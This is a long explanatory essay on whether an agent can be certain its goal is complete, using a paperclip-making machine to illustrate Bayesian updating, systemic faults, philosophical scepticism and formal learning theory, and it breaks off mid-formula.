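# Can an agent ever be certain that its goal is complete? Empirical and logical uncertainty, and when to stop

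## What is an agent judging when it judges a goal complete?

In philosophy and decision theory, an agent is anything that acts to bring about some state of affairs, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. Most everyday goals have an end. A courier with parcels to deliver must at some point conclude that the job is over and turn to something else. The courier bases that conclusion on what they have seen, remembered and worked out, any of which can be wrong. Whether such a conclusion can ever be perfectly certain is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is in doubt, covers how sure the agent should be before it stops.

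Philosophers have long taken mathematics as their model of certainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) gives Plato and Descartes as examples. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, most thinkers from antiquity to the end of the Middle Ages seem to have reserved certainty for truths that could not have been otherwise. On that view, no one could be certain that a loaf had been baked, since it might have burned instead. The idea of a science of such contingent facts came with the Scientific Revolution.

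### The goal condition and the verdict on it

Suppose a machine must make 32 paperclips to a specification. (The number comes from Nick Bostrom's argument about endless checking.) The goal condition, the state of affairs that must hold for the goal to be complete, is that 32 paperclips exist and each meets the specification. This condition is about the paperclips themselves, while the machine's evidence consists of the images from its camera, the counts in its memory and the results of its arithmetic. From this evidence the machine reaches a completion judgement, the verdict that the goal condition holds.

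The goal condition can hold even when the agent's evidence is worthless. A machine with a dead camera that signals completion at the end of every shift will be right whenever the batch happens to be good. The condition can also fail despite excellent evidence, because one clip is slightly too long.

Industrial inspectors make the same distinction. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is a guide to deciding whether an item meets a requirement, published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML; metrology is the science of measurement). Under the guide's definition, an item conforms if the true value of some property, such as its length, lies within a permissible range. The inspector has only a measurement of the true value and has to decide from that.

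### A camera, a sum and a definition

Suppose the specification calls for a length between 29.5 and 30.5 millimetres, and a knock has shifted the camera so that every clip appears 0.8 millimetres shorter than it is. A clip of 30.9 millimetres measures 30.1 and goes into the box. The machine's reasoning is sound, but it has a false picture of the world, which includes the camera. Uncertainty about the state of the world is called empirical uncertainty. The OIML guide offers procedures for handling it, but they assume that somebody has already corrected the measurements for all recognised significant systematic effects, and nobody will have corrected for a knock that went unnoticed.

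The machine can also make a mistake when its camera works. Suppose it keeps its finished clips in four trays and correctly counts 9, 8, 8 and 6, but adds them up to 32 and stops. The total is 31. Looking at the trays again would give the machine no new information, because its mistake was in the addition. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. Computer programs are a common source of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in its *New report* (2015), and the abstract describes a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program written in it but doesn't know what the program will output. For some goals, logical uncertainty is the only kind there is. A commenter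 on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a forum post about Bostrom's example, brings up a machine whose task is to calculate pi to ten decimal places. This machine doesn't need to observe anything, but it can still get a digit wrong.

Even if the camera works and the arithmetic is right, the machine might have made 32 of the wrong thing. Another commenter on the same post asks, "Now what's a paperclip?" Software that recognises paperclips in images has to tolerate some variation, because new clips will differ from the ones it was trained on, so it may also accept objects that the user would reject. The commenter argues that after a few good images, the main remaining doubt is whether these objects are what the user meant, and that any reasonably well-designed machine will ask the user.

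Metrologists call the measurement part of this problem definitional uncertainty. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it as the uncertainty that comes from the finite amount of detail in the definition of the quantity to be measured. In practice, no measurement of that quantity can have a lower uncertainty. If the specification gives a length for the clip but doesn't say whether to measure it lying loose or pressed flat, a sharper camera won't reduce the definitional uncertainty. A more detailed definition would, though some would remain.

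Asking the user works well when the user already has an answer. What the user meant is then a fact about the world, so the doubt is empirical. But the user may never have thought about star-shaped clips, and then the machine has nothing to find out until the user decides whether they count. This seems like a different problem from having a bad camera, and more evidence about the clips wouldn't solve it. The arithmetic below avoids the problem by assuming a specification that determines, for every object, whether it counts.

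### Certainty and degrees of belief

"Certain" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Psychological certainty is the highest degree of confidence, whether or not anything justifies it. Epistemic certainty is the highest degree of justification that a claim can have for an agent. Andrew Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is psychologically certain that all vaccines are dangerous but has no good evidence for it. Conversely, Fred's evidence might make it epistemically certain that some vaccines are safe while he remains unconvinced. Moon connects the two meanings with a principle from the philosopher Bob Beddor, that a claim is epistemically certain for someone exactly when that person ought to be psychologically certain of it. The machine with the knocked camera may be as confident as a machine can be, but it is harder to determine whether it ought to be.

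A definition of epistemic certainty has to include the grounds for a belief as well as its truth. It would be simpler to define certainty as belief that could not have been false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no belief in a mathematical truth could have been false, however the believer came by it. Under the simpler definition, a machine that correctly guessed 31 without adding up its trays would count as certain of the total.

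An agent can believe a claim more or less strongly without being certain of it. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and also that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every time she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. Saying only that she believes both claims leaves out this difference. A credence captures it by expressing her degree of belief as a probability, from 0 for complete confidence that a claim is false to 1 for complete confidence that it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring credences by bets. Someone who regards 80 cents as the fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if a claim is true has a credence of 0.8 in that claim. This method suits machines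 because it doesn't require a feeling of conviction.

Credences also prevent the easy mistake of calling a whole batch good because each item in it is very likely good. The same textbook chapter describes David Makinson's preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each belief looks reasonable, but together they are inconsistent. The machine faces the same problem if it has a credence of 0.99 that each clip is good, which is high enough to call every one of them good. If flaws in different clips are independent, its credence that all 32 are good should be 0.99^32, or about 0.72. To reach 0.9 for the batch, it needs a credence of about 0.9967 for each clip.

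Standard probability theory can represent the machine's doubt about its camera, but not its doubt about its sum. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as a mathematical truth does from any statement. A consequence cannot be less probable than the statement it follows from, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. By the same rule, a machine that is certain of its four tray counts must be certain that they add up to 31, though an actual machine may not be. The update that follows therefore covers only empirical uncertainty and assumes that the machine's arithmetic is correct.

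### One inspection of the batch

Before any inspection, the machine has a prior credence of 0.9 that the batch is good, meaning that all 32 clips meet the specification, perhaps because nine in ten of its earlier batches were good. The inspection passes every good batch and 5% of bad ones. This batch passes. How confident should the machine now be that the batch is good?

The quickest route to the answer goes through odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.9 amounts to odds of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9:1. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the goal condition holds than if it does not. A pass has probability 1 for a good batch and 0.05 for a bad one, which gives a ratio of 20. Bayes' theorem, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’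 Theorem* (2003) labels the odds ratio rule, says to multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{1}{0.05} = 9 \times 20 = 180$$

Odds of 180:1 correspond to a credence of 180/181, or about 0.9945. The residual uncertainty, which is the probability of error after the check, is 1/181, or about 0.55%.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 such batches, 900 are good and all of them pass. Of the 100 bad ones, 5 pass. So 905 batches pass, 900 of them good, and 900/905 is 0.9945.

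Both calculations use conditionalization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent conditionalizes by setting its credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. Here is how those steps apply to the machine.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
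| Good batch, passes | 0.900 | 0.9945 |
| Good batch, fails | 0 | 0 |
| Bad batch, passes | 0.005 | 0.0055 |
| Bad batch, fails | 0.095 | 0 |

The ratio between the two surviving possibilities is 180:1 both before and after the inspection. The probability they gain comes entirely from the last row. The handbook chapter *Conditionalization* gives two conditions for using the rule: the agent has learned the evidence with certainty, and it has learned nothing else. Here, the machine must be certain that the inspection returned a pass. A machine that partly distrusts its readout needs a different rule.

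The inspection catches 95% of bad batches, but the right credence after a pass also depends on how likely the batch was to be good beforehand. A pass multiplies the odds that the batch is good by the likelihood ratio, which is 20. Even odds become 20:1, a credence of 0.952, while a prior credence of 0.1 rises only to 0.69. Two inspectors who agree on the likelihood ratio can therefore reach different completion judgements if they disagree about how often the machine produces good batches.

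The only certainty this inspection can give the machine is that a batch that fails is bad, and that certainty comes from the example's assumption that a good batch never fails, which is the zero in the second row of the table. Real inspections reject some good items, and the OIML guide covers this error, the producer's risk, alongside the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item. Suppose the inspection wrongly fails 1% of good batches. The likelihood ratio of a pass then falls from 20 to 19.8, and the machine's credence that the batch is good after a pass is 0.9944, almost unchanged. After a fail, that credence should be about 0.087 instead of 0.

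A pass leaves the machine with a credence of 0.9945. Philosophers dispute whether any fact about the world deserves a credence of 1, so further evidence might never raise the figure that far. A separate question is whether the machine needs a credence of 1 before it may stop. The French version of Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes moral certainty as certainty sufficient to regulate our behaviour, on matters we never normally doubt even though we know that, absolutely speaking, they may be false. The physicist has this kind of certainty about her brakes when she drives to work. If moral certainty is enough for action, an agent might never reach a credence of 1 in anything and still have good reason to judge its paperclips finished.

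## Can an agent's senses ever rule out every way of being wrong?

A machine with a credence of 0.9945 that its batch of clips is good can always check again by cleaning the lens, borrowing a second camera or asking a person to measure the clips by hand. Each check would probably raise its credence. Sceptics argue that no number of checks could make it certain, because the clips could look exactly as they do and still be bad.

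### From faulty senses to a demon

The best-known version of the argument starts with ordinary mistakes. In the *First Meditation* (1641), Descartes resolves to withhold belief from anything that is not fully certain, just as he would from something plainly false, and looks for a reason to doubt each source of his beliefs. His senses have deceived him before, and he thinks it prudent never to fully trust anything that has deceived him even once. But those errors mostly concern things that are small or far away, and they give him little reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire holding a sheet of paper.

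Dreams do give Descartes a reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire. He has often been convinced of the same thing while asleep, and he can find no conclusive way to tell waking from sleeping. He then supposes that a supremely powerful and cunning spirit is doing all it can to deceive him, so that the earth, the sky and his own body may be illusions. (He also asks whether a deceiver could make him go wrong in adding two and three, but that is a doubt about reasoning rather than the senses.) In the *Second Meditation* he also supposes that nothing his memory represents ever existed. He can still be certain that he exists for as long as he is thinking, and that he seems to see a light and feel heat. By this standard, a machine could be certain that it seems to see 32 good clips, but its goal condition is about the clips themselves.

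Later philosophers replaced the demon with other scenarios. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on certainty discusses the possibility that the world came into existence five minutes ago and that everyone's older memories are false. In another standard case, a computer feeds a brain in a vat the signals that a body would have sent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, a sceptical hypothesis describes a situation in which the agent would not know the claim in question and which it could not distinguish from one in which it does know. Some of these cases are less far-fetched for a machine than for a person, since anyone with access to the right cable can replace the camera's picture with a recording.

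### The premises

For the batch of paperclips, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent knows that the batch is good only if its evidence rules out every possibility in which the batch is bad.
2. Evidence rules out a possibility only if the agent's experience or memory would have been different in it.
3. In at least one possibility the batch is bad, but the agent's experience and memory are exactly as they are now.
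4. Therefore, the agent does not know that the batch is good.

The third premise is hard to deny. In *Elusive knowledge*, David Lewis (1996) accepts that a person could be hallucinating with exactly the experiences and memories they actually have, and that nothing can eliminate this possibility. The second premise follows his account of what it means for evidence to eliminate a possibility. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which fallibilists reject because they hold that an agent can know something without having excluded every way of being wrong. Lewis thinks this sounds like a contradiction when said out loud, though he would choose it over scepticism if he had to.

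The argument looks stronger if it is about certainty instead of knowledge. A driver may know where her car is without having ruled out a theft in the last two minutes, but it would be odd for her to call its location certain while admitting that her evidence leaves a theft open. Beddor's *New Work for Certainty* notes that it is similarly odd to say it is certain that smoking causes cancer, but the evidence leaves open the possibility that it doesn't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Skepticism*, recent discussion has concentrated on lack of knowledge instead of lack of certainty. A reply that defends knowledge against the sceptic may therefore fail to show that we can be certain.

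A second version of the argument relies on closure, the principle that an agent justified in believing one claim is also justified in believing whatever that claim entails. If the machine is justified in believing that there are 32 good clips in front of it, it is also justified in believing that it isn't looking at a recording of good clips in an empty room. It doesn't seem to be justified in the second belief, so it isn't justified in the first. Fred Dretske rejected closure with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A father at the zoo knows that the animals in the pen are zebras, but he has no evidence that they aren't mules painted to look like zebras. One objection is that closure doesn't require the same evidence to support both claims, so the father might have some other reason to dismiss the mules. But even if Dretske is right, the father isn't certain that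 the animals are zebras, because he hasn't ruled out painted mules.

### The argument in probabilities

The probabilistic version doesn't depend on what "know" means. Let G be the claim that the goal condition holds, and let E be everything the agent has observed. Bayes' theorem gives its credence in G after observing E:

$$P(G \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E \mid G)\,P(G) + P(E \mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

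Suppose the prior credence P(G) is strictly between 0 and 1, and E had a positive probability of occurring. The numerator is also the first term of the denominator, so the fraction equals 1 only if the second term, P(E | ¬G)P(¬G), is 0. P(¬G) is not 0 because the prior is below 1, so P(E | ¬G) must be 0. The agent's credence can therefore reach 1 only if its evidence had zero probability of occurring if the goal condition was unmet.

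The proof holds however much evidence E contains. Ten thousand inspections count as one large E, and if there was any chance of getting all those results with a bad batch, the agent's credence that the batch is good stays below 1. With an endless supply of independent checks, the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, but it can't reach 1 after any finite number of them.

This version assumes less than the sceptic's argument, because it doesn't require a possibility that matches the agent's experience perfectly. An ordinary 5% error rate is enough to keep P(E | ¬G) above 0. It also proves less, since it shows only that some uncertainty remains, which could be as little as one part in a trillion. An agent could still be certain if it started with a credence of 1 that the goal condition holds, or if it gave probability 0 to its evidence under every way for the condition to fail. Whether either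 is reasonable depends on the principle of regularity, that every proposition the agent regards as possible gets a credence above 0, and on the closely related Cromwell's rule.

### What repeating the inspection can remove

In the earlier example, one pass raised the odds that the batch is good from 9:1 to 180:1. Suppose the inspection's 5% error rate comes from random noise, such as a flicker of the lamp, which affects each inspection independently. Each further pass then multiplies the odds by 20.

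Now add one more way to go wrong. If the batch is bad, there is a 0.001 chance that the inspector is stuck on "pass" and will pass the batch however many times it looks. The probability that a bad batch passes n times in a row is then

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.05^{\,n}$$

Only the second term shrinks with each inspection. A good batch always passes, so the odds that the batch is good are 9 divided by this probability.

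| Passes in a row | Odds with random noise only | Odds with a possible stuck inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180:1 | 177:1 |
| 2 | 3,600:1 | 2,573:1 |
| 3 | 72,000:1 | 8,001:1 |
| 4 | 1,440,000:1 | 8,944:1 |
| 5 | 28,800,000:1 | 8,997:1 |

The odds in the last column never exceed 9 divided by 0.001, which is 9,000:1, or a credence of about 0.9999. The fault accounts for only 2% of the remaining probability that the batch is bad after one pass, but 89% after three. A machine that ignored the fault would report odds of more than 28 million to one after five passes, about 3,200 times too high.

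A different kind of check can raise this ceiling. Suppose the machine shows the inspector a batch that it knows is bad. A working inspector rejects that batch 95% of the time, and a stuck one never does. If the inspector rejects it, and if an inspector stuck at the first inspection would still be stuck at this test, then the inspector was not stuck, and the odds after three passes return to about 72,000:1. A second inspector of a different make would also help, though the two might share a fault, such as using the same misprinted drawing of the clip.

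A shared fault can do more than cap confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that once an analysis allows for a systemic failure, more unanimous evidence can lower confidence in a hypothesis. This can happen to the machine if we change the example so that a working inspector wrongly fails 1% of good batches, and the 0.001 chance of a stuck inspector applies to good and bad batches alike. The odds that the batch is good then peak at about 8,592:1 after four passes. They fall to about 3,300:1 after 100 straight passes, 68:1 after 500, and 9.4:1 after 1,000, almost back to the starting odds. A working inspector would wrongly fail a good batch about ten times in 1,000 attempts, so a perfect record is strong evidence that the inspector is stuck, and a stuck inspector's passes carry no information about the clips.

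Gunn and colleagues apply their analysis to archaeological evidence, legal evidence and the repeated tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They find that even low rates of systemic failure make high confidence very hard to achieve. Some analyses of the prime-number tests underestimate the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2^80, roughly a trillion trillion. Errors this large are easy to make because multiplying the error rates of many independent checks quickly gives a number far smaller than the chance that a systemic failure affects all of them.

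The machine could expose a stuck inspector by giving it a bad batch, and a recording by moving a clip and watching whether the picture changes. Tests like these can't expose a demon or a vat. Suppose the machine is in a simulated world that responds to every movement just as a real one would, and that no good clips exist. Every test gives the result it would have given in a real room with 32 good clips. The likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is therefore 1 for any observation, and no sequence of tests can change their relative odds.

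Suppose this simulation had a prior probability of one in a million. As repeated passes all but rule out every other kind of bad batch, the odds that the batch is good approach 900,000:1 but never exceed it. The probability of the simulation rises slightly, from 1 in a million to about 1.11 in a million, because the passes are as likely under the simulation as they are with a good batch. Both possibilities therefore gain probability as the others lose it.

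Repetition therefore removes only random noise. Finding a shared fault requires a different kind of check, and no check can rule out a rival hypothesis that predicts exactly the same observations. The shared fault probably deserves the most attention, because it is much more likely than a perfect simulation and the machine can test for it. Whether a further check is worth doing is a separate question.

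### Is "certain" like "flat"?

People often call things certain, though, without seeming to claim that they have excluded a demon. Peter Unger argued in *Ignorance* (1975) that nearly all such statements are false. As Moon explains, Unger's argument relies on what he calls absolute terms, such as "flat", "straight" and "empty". A flat surface has no bumps at all, so nothing can be flatter. A block of stone that looks smooth has many irregularities under a powerful microscope, and Unger concludes that nothing, or almost nothing, is flat.

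Unger argues that being certain requires having no doubt at all, just as being flat requires having no bumps at all. If someone is certain of a claim, nobody can be more certain of anything. Someone who is certain that automobiles exist would therefore have to be as certain of that as anyone could be of their own existence. Unger finds this implausible and concludes that people are rarely if ever certain of anything. His conclusion is about psychological certainty, but a similar one follows for epistemic certainty if the belief that automobiles exist also has less than the highest possible justification.

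The drawback of this view is that it makes much ordinary speech false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who has lost his wallet and tells his wife that it can't be in the restaurant, because he didn't go there. By Unger's standard he is wrong, and his wife would be right if she said that the wallet might be on the Moon. Moon suggests that Unger would answer that talk of certainty is useful even though it is false.

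Contextualists accept Unger's point about absolute terms but deny that the standard is always the strictest one. Beddor agrees that "certain" marks the top of a scale, which is why it sounds wrong to call rain certain and add that it could be more certain. In his example, a microscopic dent may keep a satellite's antenna from counting as straight, whereas a television antenna counts as straight if nobody can notice a bend. A straight antenna has no bends that matter, but which bends matter depends on the context. Similarly, Beddor holds that a claim is certain if it is true in every relevant possibility that the agent's epistemic position leaves open. In an ordinary conversation it is certain that Marseille is in France, because nobody needs to consider an elaborate geographical hoax.

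Lewis had already treated knowledge this way. On his account, someone knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that the people talking about it are properly ignoring. Much of his paper sets out rules for what they may ignore. They may normally presume that perception and memory are working. They may never ignore the possibility that is actually true, so if a knock has shifted the camera, the machine doesn't know that its batch is good, even if it can't discover this. They also may not ignore possibilities that closely resemble the actual one, so someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it is right doesn't know the time, and the machine with the dead camera lacks knowledge for the same reason. When a mistake would be especially disastrous, they may ignore fewer possibilities.

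Lewis's last rule is that people are not ignoring a possibility if they are attending to it. In his view, sceptical arguments work by drawing attention to demons and hallucinations, which destroys knowledge until people return to ordinary concerns. This is awkward for an agent that calculates its residual uncertainty, because listing the ways it could be wrong means attending to them. A factory manager might correctly say that the machine knows the batch is good, while an engineer listing the machine's possible faults could not.

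On Beddor's version, an agent's certainty in a context is what results from conditionalizing on the assumption that none of the irrelevant possibilities obtains. After three passes, the machine's odds that the batch is good are 8,001:1 with the stuck inspector included and about 72,000:1 with it set aside. For the machine to be certain, the context must also set aside the 1 in 8,000 chance that a bad batch gets past three working inspections, which is harder to justify. Lewis holds that no one can know that their lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, because each ticket resembles the one that will win. A bad batch that gets through by luck is like the winning ticket, at least in a factory where this sometimes happens.

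Contextualism restores certainty in the sense that many ordinary statements using the word can be true, but it doesn't raise the machine's credence over all the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on certainty questions whether this is genuine certainty, because it gives immunity from doubt only in the present circumstances, and compares it to moral certainty. That seems right for a judgement that a goal is complete. If the possibility of a stuck inspector should affect whether the machine stops, leaving it out of the conversation doesn't remove the risk. Lewis similarly concedes that what matters most to jurors is how strongly they should believe in the defendant's guilt and how they should vote, not whether anyone can truly say that they know.

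### Moore's hands and Wittgenstein's hinges

The sceptic argues that nobody can rule out the demon, so nobody knows that they have hands. G. E. Moore was more confident that he had hands than that the sceptic's premises were true. Anyone who shares his confidence can reverse the argument and conclude from having a hand that no demon is making a handless person imagine one. Lewis agrees that people know many ordinary facts better than they know the premises of any philosophical argument against those facts.

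Moore also claimed to be certain that his hands exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if someone knows a claim, it is impossible for that person that the claim is false, even if their evidence doesn't logically guarantee it. On this view, the experience of seeing one's hands can make it certain that they exist, although someone without hands could have the same experience. But Moore allowed that one might want to distinguish knowledge from certainty. If certainty is the highest degree of justification, his argument supports only a claim to knowledge, because evidence that ruled out the handless case would justify the belief more strongly.

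The machine can't use the passes as evidence against a simulation without clips, because they made that simulation slightly more probable. This is a difficulty for the backwards argument, which relies on the passes to show that the clips are in front of the machine and then infers that it isn't in such a simulation. Any justification for dismissing the simulation must have been in place before the machine looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this order of justification as plausible, though some philosophers disagree.

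In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that doubting something always requires taking other things for granted. An inspector who doubts the length of a clip relies on the ruler, and on the assumption that the world didn't begin a moment ago. Wittgenstein compares the things we take for granted to the hinges on which a door turns. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers hinge propositions certain but not known, because we can know only what we can sensibly doubt or justify, and in normal circumstances nobody can sensibly doubt or justify a hinge.

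This reverses the usual result, since it offers certainty without knowledge. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the certainty is psychological or moral, not epistemic. Wittgenstein stresses that these beliefs have no grounds, and a belief that people can't bring themselves to question may still be false. Hinges also wouldn't make the goal condition certain. The belief that the world is more than five minutes old may be a hinge, but the machine still has to check whether all 32 of these clips meet the specification, with the usual chance of error.

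Crispin Wright's related reply suits an agent with a task to finish. He holds that people are entitled to accept, even without evidence, that they are not in a sceptical scenario, because otherwise they would have no justification for believing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepting a claim in his sense means acting and reasoning roughly as if one believed it. The machine could accept that its world is real and measure its clips. It could then have justified beliefs about the clips, but accepting that its world is real would give it no evidence against the simulation.

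### Can seeing guarantee what it shows?

The remaining reply rejects the assumption that the agent has the same evidence whether or not it is being deceived. Disjunctivists hold that an experience is either a case of seeing how things are or a case of merely seeming to see, and that these provide different evidence even when they feel the same. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, cites John McDowell and Duncan Pritchard for this response. Someone who sees that there is a cup on the table has that fact as a reason for belief, and they can't see that there is a cup there unless there is one. Timothy Williamson reaches a similar result by identifying an agent's evidence with what it knows. On his view, someone who knows that they have hands has more evidence than a brain in a vat to which it only seems that it has hands.

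This reply meets the condition in the probabilistic proof. If the machine's evidence is that it sees 32 good clips, that evidence has probability 0 if the batch is bad, so the machine's credence that the batch is good should go to 1. One might object that the machine rarely sees that a clip meets the specification the way a person sees a cup, because it infers the length from a measurement that could be wrong. Williamson's view also covers inferred knowledge, but it applies here only if the machine does know the length.

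Williamson doesn't equate a probability of 1 with absolute certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on his view a claim can lose that probability if new evidence destroys the knowledge. On his account, as in disjunctivism, an agent in the good case has knowledge and a guarantee of truth, but neither view gives the agent a way to test whether it is in that case. A machine that looks at real paperclips and a machine that looks at a perfect simulation of them will run the same checks and get the same readings. If both follow the rule "set your credence to 1 when you see that the batch is good", both will set it to 1, even though the machine looking at the simulation has no paperclips.

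## Would perfect senses be enough to confirm every kind of goal?

Suppose the machine's camera never errs and nobody has tampered with its picture. If the machine sees 32 good clips in front of it, it can be certain that they are there. Other goals are harder to confirm, because even perfect senses can't cover everywhere at once or detect the future. For example, a pest controller may want no rat left anywhere on an island, and an engineer may want a tank to stay full forever.

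Formal learning theory is the study of which questions an inquirer can settle as observations accumulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), by Oliver Schulte, traces the field to work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s. Kevin Kelly and other philosophers have since developed it into an account of scientific method. Learning theorists represent an agent's observations as a data stream, an infinite sequence of reports that arrive one at a time. They represent the agent's background assumptions as the set of streams it considers possible. A complete stream determines whether the goal condition holds, but at any time the agent has seen only a finite beginning of one.

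### Verifiable and refutable goals

A goal is verifiable if, whenever its condition holds, the agent eventually observes enough to rule out every possibility in which the condition fails. A goal is refutable if, whenever its condition fails, the agent eventually observes enough to rule out every possibility in which it holds. A goal that is both verifiable and refutable is decidable.

"At least 32 clips get made" is verifiable. Suppose the machine writes down a 1 for each hour in which it makes a clip and a 0 for each hour in which it doesn't. Its stream might begin 1, 1, 0, 1, with the 32nd 1 arriving in hour 40. Every continuation of that stream contains at least 32 clips, so the machine can be certain in hour 40. But the goal isn't refutable. If the machine jams for good after 31 clips, the rest of the stream is all 0s, but however many 0s have arrived, the machine can't rule out a later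 1.

"No rat is left on the island" is refutable but not verifiable. The controller records 0 for each night of empty traps and 1 for each night with a rat. The stream 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 refutes the goal on the fifth night. If there are no rats, the stream is 0s for ever, but any finite run of 0s could also be followed by a 1. The engineer has the same problem with the tank, since it could leak tomorrow however many days it has stayed full. Even refutation requires the controller to assume that any surviving rat would eventually enter a trap, because a rat that never does produces the same stream as no rat at all.

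A cleverer way of reading the traps wouldn't help. If the controller declares the island clear after 100 empty nights, she would have done the same on an island where a rat walks into a trap on night 101, because her observations up to then would have been identical. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) proves the general result that no method for judging an unverifiable claim can be sure of avoiding error and also reach the right answer whenever the claim is true. A controller who refuses any risk of error will therefore never declare an island clear, even when it is.

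### Being right in the end without knowing when

Suppose the machine's goal is instead "exactly 32 clips ever get made", which is neither verifiable nor refutable. Once there are 32 clips, another might still appear, and while there are only 31, the last one might still be on its way. But the machine can simply answer "yes" while its count is exactly 32 and "no" otherwise. Here are its answers if the 32nd clip arrives in hour 40 and a 33rd in hour 900.

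| Hours | Clips so far | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 39 | 31 or fewer | No |
| 40 to 899 | 32 | Yes |
| 900 onwards | 33 or more | No |

If the 33rd clip never comes, the answer stays at "yes" from hour 40. On every possible stream, the rule eventually gives the right answer and never changes it again, which is what it means for a goal to be decidable in the limit. The machine changes its answer at most twice, but in hour 500 it cannot tell whether it has already made its last change. The encyclopedia quotes William James as saying that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

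The rat question is also decidable in the limit. A bold controller who says "no rats" until one turns up ends up right on every stream of evidence. A sceptical controller, who says only what her evidence entails, never answers if there are no rats. Learning theorists agree with her that the next trap could always hold a rat, but they object that when there are none, she can reach the right answer only by risking a mistake.

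The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. A controller who insists for the first million nights that there is a rat, and only then switches to "no rats", is also right in the end. Learning theorists reply by adding a further aim, such as changing one's mind as few times as possible. A controller with this aim cannot say "there is a rat" when all the traps have been empty, because she would have to switch to "no rats" if they stayed empty, and then switch back if one later caught a rat. She can say "no rats" or give no opinion. But this aim doesn't determine how many empty nights she should wait before committing to an answer, so it doesn't give her a stopping rule.

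Some goals aren't decidable even in the limit. Suppose the engineer accepts that the tank will sometimes run low, but wants it eventually to stay full for good. An adversary who controls the tank and knows the engineer's method can keep the engineer from ever settling on an answer. The adversary keeps the tank full until the engineer says the trouble is over, which any successful method must eventually do if the tank stays full. It then keeps the tank low until the engineer says it isn't, and repeats this forever. A background assumption can remove the difficulty. If the engineer knows that the tank will eventually either stay full for good or stay low for good, going by the latest reading is enough to be right in the end.

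### What a finite search or a deadline assumes

Limiting the search can make the absence of rats decidable. Suppose the island has 400 burrows and rats live nowhere else. "No rat is left" then amounts to 400 claims, one for each burrow, and the controller can settle each one by looking inside. If each of a finite number of claims takes a finite number of observations to settle, then so do all of them together, and the controller can be certain after checking the last burrow.

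Her certainty depends on what she assumed at the start. The list of burrows has to be complete, and no rat may move from a burrow she hasn't inspected into one she has, or swim ashore after she has finished. If the rats can move, she could correctly find each of the 400 burrows empty and still miss a rat that was always somewhere else. An assumption about the rats could also replace the limit on the search. If any survivors would breed so fast that one must enter a trap within two years, two years of empty traps verify that the island is clear. In either case, if she doubts the assumption, she must also doubt that the goal is complete. People who run real eradication programmes have this doubt and still have to stop at some point.

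A deadline limits the time an agent must check, just as the list of burrows limits the space. "The tank stays full until the end of December" is decidable if the gauge would register any drop, because the last reading of the year settles it. But this is a different goal from keeping the tank full for ever, and it doesn't help an engineer who needs water in January. A time limit is also a suggested remedy for endless checking, but it works only if the limited goal is what the user wants.

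### Verification from random samples

So far, a single observation could rule out a possibility, but random samples usually can't. Suppose the goal is for a process to have more than a 90% chance of making a good clip each time, and the machine inspects the clips without error. A process with only a 50% chance could still make a thousand good clips in a row. This is very improbable, but it is possible, so seeing such a run doesn't rule out that the process falls short of the goal.

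Genin and Kelly therefore allow some chance of error but limit it. A claim is statistically verifiable if, for every limit above zero, some method has a chance of accepting the claim that stays within the limit if the claim is false and approaches 1 as the sample grows if the claim is true. They prove that, under mild conditions, any such claim also meets a stricter standard, in which the limit applies to the total chance of error over all sample sizes. The machine can then check after every clip and stay within the limit.

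Their proof includes a test that works for this example. After n clips, the machine accepts the claim if the proportion of good ones is at least 0.9 plus a margin:

$$t_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\alpha}}$$

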